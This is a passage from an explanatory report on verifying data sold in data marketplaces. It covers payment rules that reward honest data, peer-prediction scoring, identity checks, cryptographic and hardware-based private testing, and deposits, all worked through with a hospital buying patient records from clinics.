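Some newer papers report much better results. *D2M* (2025) describes a blockchain-based market for updates and reports that its aggregation method limits the influence of malicious sellers, in simulations with 50 to 200 sellers on small image collections. *FedMark-FM* (Tran-Truong, Le and Nguyen, 2026) reports a market that chose no dishonest sellers. Its buyer estimates each seller's Shapley value instead of judging a product by its geometry, and pays a cautious version of that estimate. The buyer deducts for signs of copying or manipulation, adds a bonus for scarce data and audits doubtful cases.

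In a test with 100 simulated sellers, this method reached 55.0% accuracy and kept the seller with rare data. Choosing sellers by volume picked 12 dishonest ones and reached 9.2% accuracy. The scarcity bonus directly addresses clinic 3's problem, which none of the filters above solves.

This evidence applies only loosely to model updates, though. The sellers in that test offered text passages for a system to look up, and a buyer can test a passage far more easily than a list of parameter changes. Tran-Truong and colleagues also included a baseline that treated all sellers equally. It also chose no dishonest sellers, and it reached 51.7%. Most of the gap between their method and the worst ones therefore came from avoiding a bad rule, and only 3.3 points came from their more elaborate pricing.

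## Payment rules that make honest data the best choice

Filters check data that a seller has already submitted. A buyer can also try to discourage cheating beforehand by choosing a payment rule under which genuine data earns more than fabricated data.

### Why payment per record rewards invention

The hospital in the running example pays $7 for every record, even if the clinic made it up for free instead of spending $6 to collect it. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation*, point out that this kind of payment encourages sellers to submit very large fabricated datasets.

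Paying each clinic by how much its data improves test results, as Shapley-based pay does, can also reward dishonesty. Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, warn that a biased test set encourages sellers to bias their data in the same direction, and that many buyers have no test set at all. Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025), in *From Fairness to Truthfulness*, show that Shapley-based pay also does not ensure that sellers state their costs truthfully.

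Another option is to pay each clinic according to how well its data agrees with the other clinics' data. If the others have all sent genuine records, a clinic agrees with them best by sending genuine records too. Honesty by everyone is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no clinic gains by changing only its own behaviour.

### Scoring one report against another

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser developed this idea for product reviews, where nobody can look up the right answer. They called it the peer-prediction method. Their numerical example, applied to the hospital, shows that simply paying people to agree does not work.

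Suppose the hospital pays radiologists to label scans "clear" or "suspicious". Half the scans come from healthy patients, and a radiologist sees 85% of these as clear. The other half come from patients whose tumours are hard to spot, and a radiologist sees 45% of these as clear. A radiologist who sees something suspicious should still expect a colleague to call the same scan clear 54% of the time. If the hospital paid for matching labels, she would earn more on average by writing "clear".

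The hospital should instead treat her label as a prediction of her colleague's. From the percentages above, it calculates that the colleague will write "clear" with a probability of 71% if she wrote "clear" and 54% if she wrote "suspicious". Her score is the logarithm of the probability, given her label, of what the colleague actually wrote. If she saw something suspicious, she can expect a score of −0.69 for saying so and −0.75 for writing "clear", so she does better by being honest. This logarithmic score is one of several "proper scoring rules", under which people do best by reporting what they believe. The hospital can multiply all scores by a positive number or add a constant without changing which label is better.

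The payments must also make it worthwhile for the radiologist to read the scan. Miller and colleagues mention the news site Slashdot, which gave users points for rating comments and found that some rated them faster than anyone could read them. Suppose that reading a scan carefully costs a radiologist $6 of her time. In the example, reading it raises her average score by 0.024 compared with always writing "clear", so the hospital must pay about $250 per point of score to cover her $6. If payments can never be negative, the average label costs the hospital about $150.

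The price is so high because these radiologists often disagree, which makes one label a poor check on another. More reliable labels would cost less. The hospital could also lower the price by allowing negative payments, secured by a deposit. Scoring each radiologist against several colleagues and averaging the scores makes her pay vary less, but it doesn't lower her average pay.

### From labels to datasets

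*Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) took the idea from reviews to the purchase of personal data, from people who care about their privacy. Chen, Shen and Zheng then extended it to sellers who each hold a dataset of many records. Suppose that the hospital wants to estimate an unknown quantity θ, such as how common a mutation is. Let *p*(θ) be the probability that everyone gives to each value of θ beforehand, and *p*(θ|*D*) the probability after seeing dataset *D*. The score for two sellers' datasets is

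PMI(*D*₁, *D*₂) = Σ *p*(θ|*D*₁) *p*(θ|*D*₂) / *p*(θ)

The sum runs over all possible values of θ. PMI (pointwise mutual information) measures how much more likely the second dataset is once the first is known.

Suppose the mutation is equally likely to be common or rare, and clinic 2's genuine records make "common" 90% likely. If clinic 1's records also make it 90% likely, the score is (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 1.64. If clinic 1 invents records that make "rare" 90% likely, the score falls to 0.36. Records that carry no information about the mutation get a score of 1. Paying by the logarithm of this score applies the radiologists' rule to whole datasets.

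Honesty is an equilibrium because a seller can't add information about other people's data by altering its own. The proof assumes that the datasets are related only through θ, that everyone accepts the same prior *p*(θ) and the same model of how the data arise, and that the buyer can verify identities so that each seller submits only once.

The basic guarantee is also weak. It ensures only that a seller can't earn more by lying, which a flat fee does too. For some types of data, Chen, Shen and Zheng prove the stronger result that a seller expects to earn less if its records lead to a wrong estimate of θ. Even then, a clinic with 1,000 patients, 300 of whom have the mutation, could earn the same by sending 1,000 invented patients, 300 of them with the mutation. The invented records do no harm if the hospital only wants to know how common the mutation is, but they would ruin a model trained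 on the patients' other details.

Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* that the payments can also exceed any budget. Chen, Shen and Zheng can always keep payments within a budget if the buyer purchases repeatedly, but for a single purchase they can do so only for certain types of data.

### A marketplace in which two sellers collect the data

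These rules for datasets assume that sellers already have their data. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy studied a market in which sellers have to pay to collect it. Several buyers want to know the average of a measurement, such as a blood value, that follows a normal distribution with known variance σ². A broker knows what each seller's records cost to collect, sells the data to the buyers and passes the money to the sellers.

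The cheapest plan would be to have the lowest-cost seller collect everything, but the broker would then have nothing to compare its data with. So the broker asks the cheapest seller for all but one of the records and the second-cheapest for the remaining one. It pays each of them

collection cost + share of the surplus + *d* × (expected squared gap − actual squared gap)

The gap is the difference between the two sellers' averages, and *d* = *cn*²/σ², where *c* is the seller's cost per record and *n* is the number of records the broker requested. A seller that submits any other number of records gets no payment, and the deduction for the gap still applies. If both sellers are honest, the last term averages zero. The buyers' prices change by the same total, so buyers pay less when the two averages differ.

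Suppose the standard deviation is 10 units and the broker wants 100 records. Clinic 1 is to collect 99 records at $6 each, and clinic 2 is to collect one at $7, which makes *d* about 588 for clinic 1. If clinic 1 collects fewer than 99, it can invent the rest without changing its average, but that average will be less accurate and the expected gap will be larger.

| Genuine records clinic 1 collects | Collection cost | Expected deduction due to its own sampling error | Total |
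|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $60 | $5,881 | $5,941 |
| 50 | $300 | $1,176 | $1,476 |
| 99 | $594 | $594 | $1,188 |
| 150 | $900 | $392 | $1,292 |

The total is lowest at the 99 records that the broker requested. One record from clinic 2 is enough because that record's average error does not depend on what clinic 1 does.

But a single record is a very noisy check. Clinic 1's payment would have a standard deviation of about $84,000 for $594 of work, and would often be negative. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy allow negative payments, and note that payments vary less when equally cheap sellers split the work equally. If each clinic collected 50 records, the standard deviation of clinic 1's payment would fall to about $850, and collection would cost only $49 more in total.

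### What no payment rule can do

Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy prove that no payment rule in their market can make honesty a seller's best choice even when the other sellers cheat, except rules that lead nobody to collect any data. If all the other sellers invent their data, none of it depends on the true average, so the broker can't use it to tell whether the last seller's numbers are close to that average. That seller can draw numbers from a normal distribution of its own choosing, get paid at least as much as for genuine ones and save the cost of collection.

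Their other impossibility result limits the total benefit a market can achieve when everyone is honest in equilibrium. Total benefit is the data's value to buyers minus the cost of collection. At least two sellers must collect data, because a lone collector would rather invent it. The cheapest way to meet this requirement is to buy one record from the second-cheapest seller and the rest from the cheapest, which adds the difference between their costs per record. The total benefit therefore falls short of the ideal by at least that difference. The marketplace falls short by exactly that much, and so does its sellers' profit, because buyers pay the data's full value on average.

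In the example the shortfall is $1, so honesty costs almost nothing in theory. But few clinics could accept such a gamble over $594 of work, so a real market would probably have to buy more than one check record.

The broker also has to know the sellers' costs. If it had to ask sellers for them, a clinic that planned to invent its records could report a lower cost than any honest clinic and win the job. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy leave this problem to later work.

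They also assume that sellers know nothing about the average beforehand. If clinic 1 could look up the average in published statistics, accurate to about one unit, it would know roughly as much as if it had collected 100 records. It could then invent all 99 records and face an expected deduction of about $588, compared with a total of $1,188 if it collected them. Sellers of real medical data usually know something about typical patients, so this could be a serious weakness.

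### Comparing whole distributions

Comparing averages can fail when the data is not normal, as Clinton and colleagues found in simulations. They adapted the Cramér–von Mises test, a statistical method from the 1920s that compares whole distributions. To score clinic 1 on its patients' ages, the simplest version of their rule works as follows:

1. Pool the other clinics' records and pick one patient at random. Suppose this patient is 62.
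2. Calculate the share of clinic 1's patients who are 62 or younger, say 55%.
3. Calculate the same share among the rest of the pool, say 58%.
4. Square the difference. The result, 0.0009, is clinic 1's loss, and a larger loss means lower pay.

For images and text, the buyer runs each item through a neural network that turns it into several hundred numbers. The buyer then calculates a loss for each number and averages the losses.

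This version does not make honesty exactly the best choice, so the main version changes step 2. The buyer combines clinic 1's records with a prior (a shared belief about which distributions are likely) to make the best guess at the share in the pool, instead of using clinic 1's share directly. Changing the records can only make that guess worse on average.

Clinton and colleagues prove that, in this version, it is a Nash equilibrium for every seller to be honest, and an honest seller's expected loss falls whenever it submits more data. Either property is easy to achieve alone. If the buyer pays everyone the same, nobody gains by lying, but nobody has a reason to collect more data. If it pays by quantity, sellers have a reason to submit more data, but also to fabricate it.

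They also limit the loss that an honest seller can expect. The share calculated from *n* random records has an average squared error of at most 1/(4*n*). With *n* records of its own and *m* records from other sellers to compare them with, an honest seller's expected loss is therefore at most

¼ (1/*n* + 1/*m*)

With 100 records of its own and 1,000 from others, this is ¼ × (0.01 + 0.001) = 0.00275. For continuous measurements, the factor is ⅙ instead of ¼, which gives about 0.0018.

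Buyers rarely have a usable prior for photographs or essays, so they would need the simpler version, in which honesty is only approximately the best choice. The theorem caps a seller's gain from lying at the same 0.00275, but an honest seller's expected loss is no more than that, so the guarantee doesn't rule out a lie that removes the whole loss. The buyer can lower this cap by adding some of the other sellers' records to the seller's own before step 2. Adding 450 of the 1,000 and keeping 550 for comparison reduces it to about 0.0009.

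### Experiments with generated images and text

Clinton and colleagues tested the simpler version on photographs of flowers and on questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles. In each test, one seller used a generative model to make as many fakes as it had real records, and submitted both. For the photographs, a small diffusion model turned each real picture into a new one. For the questions, the seller gave Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, five real questions at a time and asked for five more in the same style.

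| Data | Seller's real records | Average loss if honest | Average loss with fakes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 100 | 0.0015 | 0.0040 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0032 |
| Questions | 500 | 0.0003 | 0.0011 |
| Questions | 2,500 | 0.00003 | 0.0005 |

Adding fake data made the loss about three to four times as large for the smaller datasets and about 16 times as large for the larger ones. The differences were many times the standard errors.

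Three simpler comparisons, including one of averages, also gave higher losses to the seller with fakes in all four tests. They did worse in simulations. In one, each record was a yes or a no, and a seller invented extra records by tossing a fair coin or by copying the proportions in its own data. Each of the simpler comparisons rewarded at least one of these tricks, while the main version of the new rule penalised both.

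The experiments with photographs and questions used weak generators to make the fakes. Far better generators exist in 2026, and a seller could use the same public neural network as the buyer to select the fakes that best match real data. Clinton and colleagues did not test better generators, this kind of selection, or a seller that replaces real records with fakes.

### How large the payments would have to be

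The losses in the table are small, so their effect on pay depends on how the buyer converts them into money. For sellers who already have their data, Clinton and colleagues propose dividing a fixed budget equally and reducing each seller's share by a fraction equal to its loss. If the hospital offers its ten clinics $7,000 each, a loss of 0.0002 costs a clinic $1.40 and a loss of 0.0032 costs it $22.40. This $21 difference is enough to deter a clinic from adding fakes to data it already has, because the fakes earn it nothing. But it won't deter a clinic that can save $3,000 by collecting data from 500 patients instead of 1,000 and inventing the rest.

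For sellers who must collect their data, Clinton and colleagues have another rule that multiplies the loss by a larger factor. It works only if a clinic's share of the data's value to the buyer, multiplied by the reduction in expected loss from one more record, is at least the cost of collecting that record. If the expected loss with *n* records is about 1/(6*n*), adding a record to 100 reduces it by about 1/60,000. At $6 a record, the hospital would have to value each clinic's 100 records at about $360,000, and it would pay out nearly all of that for $600 of work. With 1,000 records per clinic, the required value is about $36 million.

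By a rough estimate, the marketplace for averages has the same problem. Once a seller has 100 records, one more barely improves the estimated average, so pay has to rise very steeply with accuracy to make that record worth collecting.

### Several accounts with one owner

Peer comparison is useful only if the peers are independent. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that raters could collude, while Chen, Shen and Zheng rule out collusion by assumption, requiring verified identities.

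The marketplace for averages is especially exposed because it has only two collectors. If one operator runs both, it can invent 99 records and one check record with the same average. The gap is then zero, and in the example above the operator collects a bonus of about $59,400 for data that cost nothing.

Comparison with a large pool is safer as long as most of the pool is honest. The table gives each seller's loss as a percentage of a lone cheat's loss. It assumes that there are ten equal-sized sellers and that all the fake accounts among them draw on the same invented distribution, and it ignores chance differences.

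| Fake accounts among the ten | Loss of each fake account | Loss of each honest seller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1% |
| 2 | 79% | 5% |
| 6 | 20% | 44% |

Clinics 9 and 10 would therefore avoid about a fifth of the penalty by backing each other up. An operator with six accounts would earn more per account than honest sellers.

### When everyone invents

These rules have other equilibria besides honesty. Suppose both radiologists write "clear" on every scan without looking. Each label then predicts the other fairly well, and each radiologist scores −0.34 every time, compared with an average of −0.63 for honest work. At the rate calculated earlier, they earn about $225 a label instead of $150. Neither gains by changing alone, because "clear" is the best answer when the other radiologist always writes it.

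With labels, the hospital can avoid rewarding this particular trick by paying for agreement on the same scan and deducting the rate at which the two radiologists agree on different scans. Radiologists who always write "clear" agree equally often in both cases, so they earn nothing.

The trick is harder to defeat when the product is a dataset. Sellers who all ask the same popular chatbot for records of 1,000 typical cancer patients will get similar records, even if they never communicate. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy prove that, in the market they model, no payment rule based only on submissions can make collecting real data worth the cost to a seller when all the others fabricate theirs.

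The buyer can resolve the deadlock with genuine data of its own. Miller and colleagues note that a buyer with independent information could pay people for predicting it. The hospital could keep its 500 reference records secret and treat them as one more seller's submission, so that at least one peer would be honest. However, clinics could again gain by matching the hospital's own patients, and clinic 9 could still use the published statistics to do so.

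### Honest sellers with different patients

Both the marketplace and the distribution rule assume that all honest sellers draw their data from the same population. Clinic 3, which serves the mining town, would be penalized for not fitting that assumption, even if its data were honest. Suppose the broker asks it and an ordinary clinic for 50 blood measurements each, and miners' values average five units higher. If the standard deviation is 10 units and each record costs $6, clinic 3's expected deduction rises by $3,750, although its honest work cost only $300.

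Under the distribution rule, a difference of that size produces a loss of about 0.022. That is eight times the largest loss an honest clinic with 100 ordinary patients should expect, and far more than the cheats' losses in the experiments. Clinic 3 could improve its score by leaving out the miners, so the rule would give it a reason to withhold the records that the hospital can't get elsewhere.

Miller and colleagues suggest handling raters with different tastes by estimating from past ratings how each type of rater tends to respond and adjusting the predictions accordingly. The hospital could do something similar by comparing clinic 3 only with other clinics in mining towns. It would need at least one other such clinic with a different owner, and it would have to group the clinics without relying on their own descriptions. If clinic 3 is the only source of such patients, no comparison with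 peers can establish whether its records are genuine.

### Saboteurs with money from elsewhere

A saboteur's reward comes from outside the market, so the market's payments for honesty have to outweigh it. Miller and colleagues show that a buyer can do this by scaling up all its payments, if it can guess the size of the outside reward. Suppose a rival offers a radiologist $100 for each suspicious scan she marks clear. In the example, honesty improves her expected score on such a scan by only 0.069, so the hospital would have to pay about $1,450 per point. If payments can't be negative, that comes to nearly $900 per label on average, and the hospital would have to pay it to every radiologist because it doesn't know who received the offer.

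Poisoning is even harder to deter, because squaring the difference makes the penalty for a small amount of poison very low. If clinic 9 hides the scanner-code trigger in 50 of its 1,000 records, no share that the hospital calculates can move by more than five percentage points. This adds at most about 0.0025 to clinic 9's loss, which costs it $17.50 of its $7,000. For 250 poisoned records among 100,000, the cost is about four cents.

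The hospital could multiply every loss by 400, so that 50 poisoned records might cost clinic 9 its whole payment. But an honest clinic with 1,000 records could then expect to lose up to about $780 by chance, most of the $1,000 profit it makes at these prices, and clinic 3 would probably lose everything.

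## Proving where data came from and testing it before purchase

Buyers can use filters and payment rules to judge a seller by its data. They can also ask the seller for proof, but they need to know what the proof covers. Clinic 9 could deliver records of its 1,000 invented patients with a valid digital signature and a sound mathematical proof that the records improve the hospital's model, but neither would show that any of the patients exist.

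Proofs can support three separate claims: that nobody has changed the data since someone signed it, that a calculation on the data is correct, and that the records are true.

| Tool | Shows the data is unchanged | Shows a calculation is correct | Shows the records are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash or digital signature | Yes | No | No |
| Provenance record (a written history of the dataset) | Only if signed | No | No |
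| Identity check on the seller | No | No | No |
| Secure hardware, zero-knowledge proof or joint encrypted calculation | Yes, if the seller committed to the data beforehand | Yes | No |
| Signature by a camera or instrument | Yes | No | Partly |

### Signatures and provenance records

A clinic signs a file by calculating the file's hash and combining it with a private key that only the clinic holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the clinic signed this exact file. The hospital can therefore detect whether a broker altered the records on the way, and the clinic can't easily deny having supplied them.

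The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (May 2025), issued jointly with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends that whoever changes a dataset digitally sign the new version. It also recommends keeping a signed log that people can add to but not rewrite. The guidance gives no figures on how many organisations do this.

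Some image collections are only lists of links, and each buyer downloads the pictures. When the domain of a website on the list expires, an attacker can buy it and put different pictures behind the links. The NSA estimates that buying enough domains for an effective attack costs about $1,000, and $60 for one collection. If the list includes a hash of every picture, the buyer can discard any picture that no longer matches its hash.

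In the other attack, someone edits Wikipedia just before one of its twice-monthly snapshots, so editors have no time to undo the change. The guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Hashes don't help, because the false text is already in the snapshot when anyone calculates them. Likewise, signatures don't protect buyers from a dishonest data seller, who can fabricate records before signing them.

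Provenance records have the same limit. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, publishes a standard list of facts to accompany a dataset, including who issued it, how they produced it, which other datasets it draws on and what uses they permit. The seller supplies these facts, so clinic 9 can complete the form as easily as clinic 1. The form is still useful because it gives honest sellers a place to declare machine-generated data and replaces a vague impression of authenticity with a specific written statement.

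The NSA also suggests that buyers require a certificate that the data contains no known compromised material. Op4G's managers would presumably have signed one, and a broker that had never checked for poisoned data could sign it honestly because it covers only known problems.

### Checking who the seller is

Voting, peer comparison and Shapley payments all work better when each account has a different owner. Identity checks at sign-up don't guarantee this, since they show only that the owner of the identity document took part in the sign-up, not who uses the account later. Outlier requires every contributor to pass an identity check, but people still trade its verified accounts.

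These checks mainly make each extra account cost money. One trader asked AlgorithmWatch's reporters for $150 in total for an account. In the earlier copying example, a second account earned its owner an extra sixth of the data's worth. For data worth $7,000, that is about $1,170, so a $150 cost would not stop the copying.

Checking an institution can be more thorough. The hospital can look a clinic up in a register of licensed providers, call the number listed there instead of the one the seller gave, and ask who owns it. Clinics 9 and 10 have different names, addresses and bank accounts, so comparing their paperwork would not link them, but a register of owners might, unless the operator put one clinic in a relative's name.

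### Testing data without seeing it

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets*, describe the two usual ways around the verification paradox. The seller can run the buyer's test and report the result, which it may make up, or it can hand over the data first and risk not being paid. The researchers argue for a private test that reveals only the score to the parties. In their simplified model of a sale, a buyer that knows the score never loses money on a purchase, and a seller that knows it can charge more for data that is better than expected.

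One way to run such a test is on secure hardware, a processor with an area of memory that even the machine's owner can't read.

1. The hospital and the clinic agree on a test program, and each calculates its hash.
2. The processor loads the program into the protected memory and produces a report containing the program's hash, signed with a key that the manufacturer built in.
3. Both parties check the report. The clinic then sends its records and the hospital sends its model and reference set, all encrypted so that only the protected program can read them.
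4. The program trains and tests the model, and outputs only the score.

The program works on unencrypted data inside the protected memory, so this method needs far less extra computation than the alternatives. Older versions had little protected memory, but Song and colleagues note that newer ones from Intel and AMD offer gigabytes of it. The parties must still trust the manufacturer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SecDVA*, add that the machines are expensive and that researchers keep finding ways to extract secrets from them, by physical tampering or by observing side effects of the computation.

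### Calculating on hidden numbers

Secure multi-party computation, a way to calculate jointly on encrypted data, avoids the need to trust a chip maker. Each party splits every private number into two random-looking shares and gives one to the other party. If the clinic's number is 3, it might keep 103 and send −100, from which the hospital learns nothing useful. To add two hidden numbers, each party adds the shares it holds.

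Multiplication needs help from a third party, the dealer. In advance, the dealer picks two random numbers, say *a* = 10 and *b* = 7, and gives the parties shares of *a*, *b* and their product, 70. To multiply the hidden numbers *x* = 3 and *y* = 4, the parties reveal only the differences *a* − *x* = 7 and *b* − *y* = 3. Then they use their shares to calculate

70 − 7*b* − 3*a* + 7 × 3 = 70 − 49 − 30 + 21 = 12

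Neither party knows *a* or *b*, so the differences don't reveal *x* or *y*. But the parties must exchange messages for every multiplication, and a neural network needs an enormous number of multiplications.

Peng and colleagues describe two ways a seller can cheat in such a test. If the true score is 2 and the clinic's share of it is 52, the clinic can change its share to 57 so that the hospital reads a score of 7. Stronger protocols attach an authentication code to each share, so the hospital detects the change. The clinic can also enter a better dataset than the one it plans to deliver. To prevent this, the clinic must first publish a commitment, a code that hides the data but matches only that data.

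SecDVA combines these safeguards:

1. The clinic publishes a commitment to its records.
2. Both parties split their inputs into shares.
3. They check that the shared records match the commitment, and stop if they don't.
4. Working only on shares, they estimate how training on the records would change the hospital's model and how much this would help on the hospital's test data.
5. They put together the shares of the final score and nothing else.

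If the hospital buys the data, it can check the delivery against the same commitment. Wang and colleagues have the trading platform act as dealer. They assume that it follows the rules and doesn't collude with either side, because its reputation is at stake. This is a strong assumption, since the platform may earn a fee on every sale.

### A cheaper test that rewards wrong labels

*PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2025) saves time by not training at all. The buyer first makes a smaller imitation of its model. The seller picks a sample, such as 50 records out of 1,000, and the buyer checks that randomly chosen other records resemble it. The two sides run only the model's first layers under joint encryption. The buyer must reveal the middle layers to the seller, who runs them, and the buyer runs the last ones. Each side then proves that a random selection of its steps was correct.

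The random checks can miss small irregularities. If one in 10 of the seller's records resembles nothing in the sample, 20 checks will miss all such records 12% of the time. If only one in 100 does, the checks will miss them all 82% of the time.

The score is higher when the records are more varied, the model is less sure about them and its errors on them are larger. Large errors raise the score because a model can learn a lot from records it gets wrong. But false labels also produce large errors. Suppose the hospital's model gives a sick patient a 90% chance of being sick. By the usual measure, the error is 0.11 if the clinic labels the patient sick and 2.30 if it labels the patient healthy. Clinic 9's swapped diagnoses could therefore outscore clinic 1's honest ones. Wong and colleagues assume somebody has already confirmed that the data is authentic.

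### Proving that the broker calculated correctly

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party do a calculation alone and still convince everyone else that the result is correct. The proof in martFL (2023) covers only how a buyer weighted the updates, but *ZK-Value* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to the valuation of the data itself.

ZK-Value gives the example of a broker that divides a drug company's $1 million among several hospitals and quietly moves 5% of it from a small rural hospital to a large client. The rural hospital sees only a smaller payment, and privacy rules stop everyone else from recalculating it. In ZK-Value, the sellers and the buyer publish cryptographic commitments to their data and send the data to the broker. The broker calculates approximate Shapley values and publishes a proof that they follow from the committed data.

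The usual shortcut for Shapley values compares every seller record with every test record, and a proof would have to cover each comparison. ZK-Value sorts the records into buckets, using a hash designed to put similar records together, and proves only how many records of each kind are in each bucket. The researchers corrupted a tenth of the training records in 12 datasets to test how well the scores identified them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the bucket method scored at most 0.033 below the usual shortcut at finding mislabelled records. They report the same limit for records with noisy values, but their results include a gap of 0.076 on one dataset.

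### What the tests cost

| System | What it calculated | Data | Time | Messages or proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecDVA | Estimated effect of training, under joint encryption | One batch of images | 2 h 23 min | 6,674 GB |
| PrivaDE | Score without training, partly under joint encryption | 1,000 images of digits | 13 min, including 45 s after preparation | 436 GB |
| ZK-Value | Proof of Shapley values | Tables of 5,404 to 10,000 records | 6 to 135 s | 356 to 680 MB |
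| ZK-Value | Proof of Shapley values | 50,000 and 60,000 images, each reduced to 768 numbers | 38 and 24 min | About 1,200 MB |

ZK-Value needs much less computation because its broker sees all the data unencrypted. It therefore suits sellers who trust the broker to see their records but not to pay them fairly. Anyone can check its proofs in under five seconds.

SecDVA's figures are for a small image model, and the researchers applied the method only to its last attention layer. They used batches of 32 images. If the 2 hours 23 minutes covers one batch, 1,000 images would take about three days. The researchers simulated a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. At 1 gigabit per second, sending the messages for one batch would take nearly 15 hours, and sending PrivaDE's messages for its 1,000 digits would take about an hour.

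Individual steps have become much faster. SecDVA checks 32 megabytes of data against a commitment in two milliseconds with a negligible chance of error, while the method of Peng and colleagues took 119 seconds and had about a 1% chance of error. Training is still the bottleneck, so a developer buying data for a model with billions of parameters would probably have to use secure hardware, or test the data on a much smaller model and hope that the result carries over.

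The score from a private test also reveals some of the seller's data. In one example from Peng and colleagues, Amazon wants to know how many of its customers appear on Instagram's list of users interested in photography. If Amazon submits a list of one customer, the score shows whether that person is on Instagram's list. Requiring longer lists doesn't solve this, because Amazon could submit two long lists that differ by one name and compare the scores. The seller has to limit the number of tests or add noise to the scores.

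### Correct proofs about invented patients

The proofs above show that the seller committed to some dataset and that this dataset produces a certain score. Clinic 9's dataset of invented patients meets both conditions. A more powerful proof system wouldn't change this, because it would still start from the numbers the clinic enters and couldn't check whether the patients exist. The clinic's backdoor would also pass both private and open tests.

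To support the claim that records are true, someone has to vouch for them before the calculation starts. Wong and colleagues give this job to a data authority, which verifies a seller's data and itself publishes the commitment. They don't specify how the authority would check the data, so the buyer has to trust the authority instead of the seller.

Devices can also sign data as they record it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and Google, publishes a standard for doing this with photographs and other media. A camera hashes each picture and uses a built-in key to sign the hash, along with details such as the time. Editing software can add a signed record of each change. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, attach these "content credentials" to photographs. The NSA also recommends them, but warns that they alone do not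 show whether content is true.

If the clinics' scanners and blood analysers signed their results, clinic 9 would have to run 1,000 samples instead of typing in 1,000 made-up patients. If running a sample cost $4 of the $6 that a genuine record costs, cheating would save $2 a record instead of $6. The clinic could split one person's blood between many tubes, but the results would be so alike that a search for copies might find them. It also couldn't put a rare code in the scanner-type field without a scanner that produces that code.

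A doctor enters the diagnosis, so the instrument's signature does not cover it. Clinic 9 could still mark sick patients healthy, and it could use something visible in the scan as its trigger, such as a small metal marker on the patient's gown. Signing by the instrument therefore protects better against a seller that wants to save money than against a saboteur, who needs to alter only a few records.

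The signing device can also be flawed. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued for one camera model, after a user showed that the camera's multiple-exposure mode would sign a picture from another camera. Even a photograph of a screen can carry a valid signature.

Removing a patient's name to comply with privacy rules changes the hash and breaks the signature. If the instrument signs each field separately, the clinic can withhold the name and the hospital can still check the rest. Old company emails have a similar problem. Many mail servers already sign outgoing messages, so a buyer could often confirm which domain a message came from if the sender's old public key is still available. But removing identities from the text, as the seller was to do in the Spirit Airlines sale, would break most of those signatures.

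Clinic 3, the honest clinic in the mining town, might benefit most from signed instruments, because its patients are unusual and comparisons with other clinics can't verify its data. A signature from its blood analyser is equally valid whether the results look normal or strange. The hospital would probably still have to send someone to confirm that the analyser is at clinic 3 and that the blood it tested came from miners.

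## Deposits, audits, contracts and legal liability

Signatures and proofs can't show that a clinic's patients exist, so the hospital may still buy invented records. It can discourage fabrication by making sellers lose money if it later finds that they cheated. The threat of a penalty also matters to honest sellers, who may leave a market where buyers can't tell their data from anyone else's.

### Akerlof's market for lemons

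In the earlier example of adverse selection, honest sellers left once fabricated records exceeded 40% of the supply. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that a market can disappear even when every product in it is worth something. In his example, used-car owners know which cars are lemons (bad cars), but buyers know only the average quality.

Suppose clinics hold batches of records whose value to them is spread evenly between $0 and $20,000, and each batch is worth 50% more to a hospital. Both sides could gain from the sale of every batch. But the hospital can't tell the batches apart, so it has to offer one price. If it offers $10,000, only clinics whose batches are worth less than that to them will sell. The average batch on offer is then worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to the hospital, which loses an average of $2,500 per purchase. If the hospital cuts its offer to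 $7,500, more clinics withdraw and the average batch is worth only $5,625 to it. At any price, the average batch is worth at most three quarters of what the hospital pays, so it buys nothing.

Akerlof counts lost trade as a cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose. The argument is weaker for existing data, because a clinic, for example, keeps its records after selling a copy and may accept a low price for good ones. It is stronger for made-to-order data, because the seller has to recover the cost of collection and good records cost more to collect than bad ones.

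"The Market for 'Lemons'" lists several remedies for buyers' uncertainty about quality. A guarantee moves the risk from buyer to seller, a brand name lets a disappointed customer retaliate by buying less in future, and a licence certifies a seller's competence. A deposit is a kind of guarantee that the seller pays in advance.

### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose a buyer pays *P* for a dataset and holds a deposit *D* from the seller. Cheating saves the seller *c*. The buyer catches cheating with probability *p* and wrongly accuses an honest seller with probability *f*. An accused seller loses both the payment and the deposit.

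If collecting the data honestly costs *C*, an honest seller can expect to make (1 − *f*)*P* − *fD* − *C*. A cheat can expect (1 − *p*)*P* − *pD* − *C* + *c*. Honesty pays at least as well if

*D* ≥ *c*/(*p* − *f*) − *P*

*OVIG* (2026) derives the same condition for companies that train models on a customer's behalf.

Suppose a buyer pays $100,000 for data that costs $60,000 to collect and nothing to fabricate. The buyer catches 20% of cheats and wrongly accuses 2% of honest sellers. The deposit has to be at least 60,000/(0.20 − 0.02) − 100,000, or about $233,000.

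A saboteur may also earn a reward from outside the market. If a rival offers it $1 million for poisoning the data, the buyer has to add that sum to *c*, and the deposit rises to about $5.8 million. *OVIG* assumes that a cheat collects its outside reward only if it escapes detection, which lowers the deposit to about $4.7 million. The higher figure is right if the rival pays whether or not the saboteur is caught.

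The table shows how both deposits depend on the detection rate, with the false accusation rate fixed at 2%. An honest seller would make $40,000 without false accusations.

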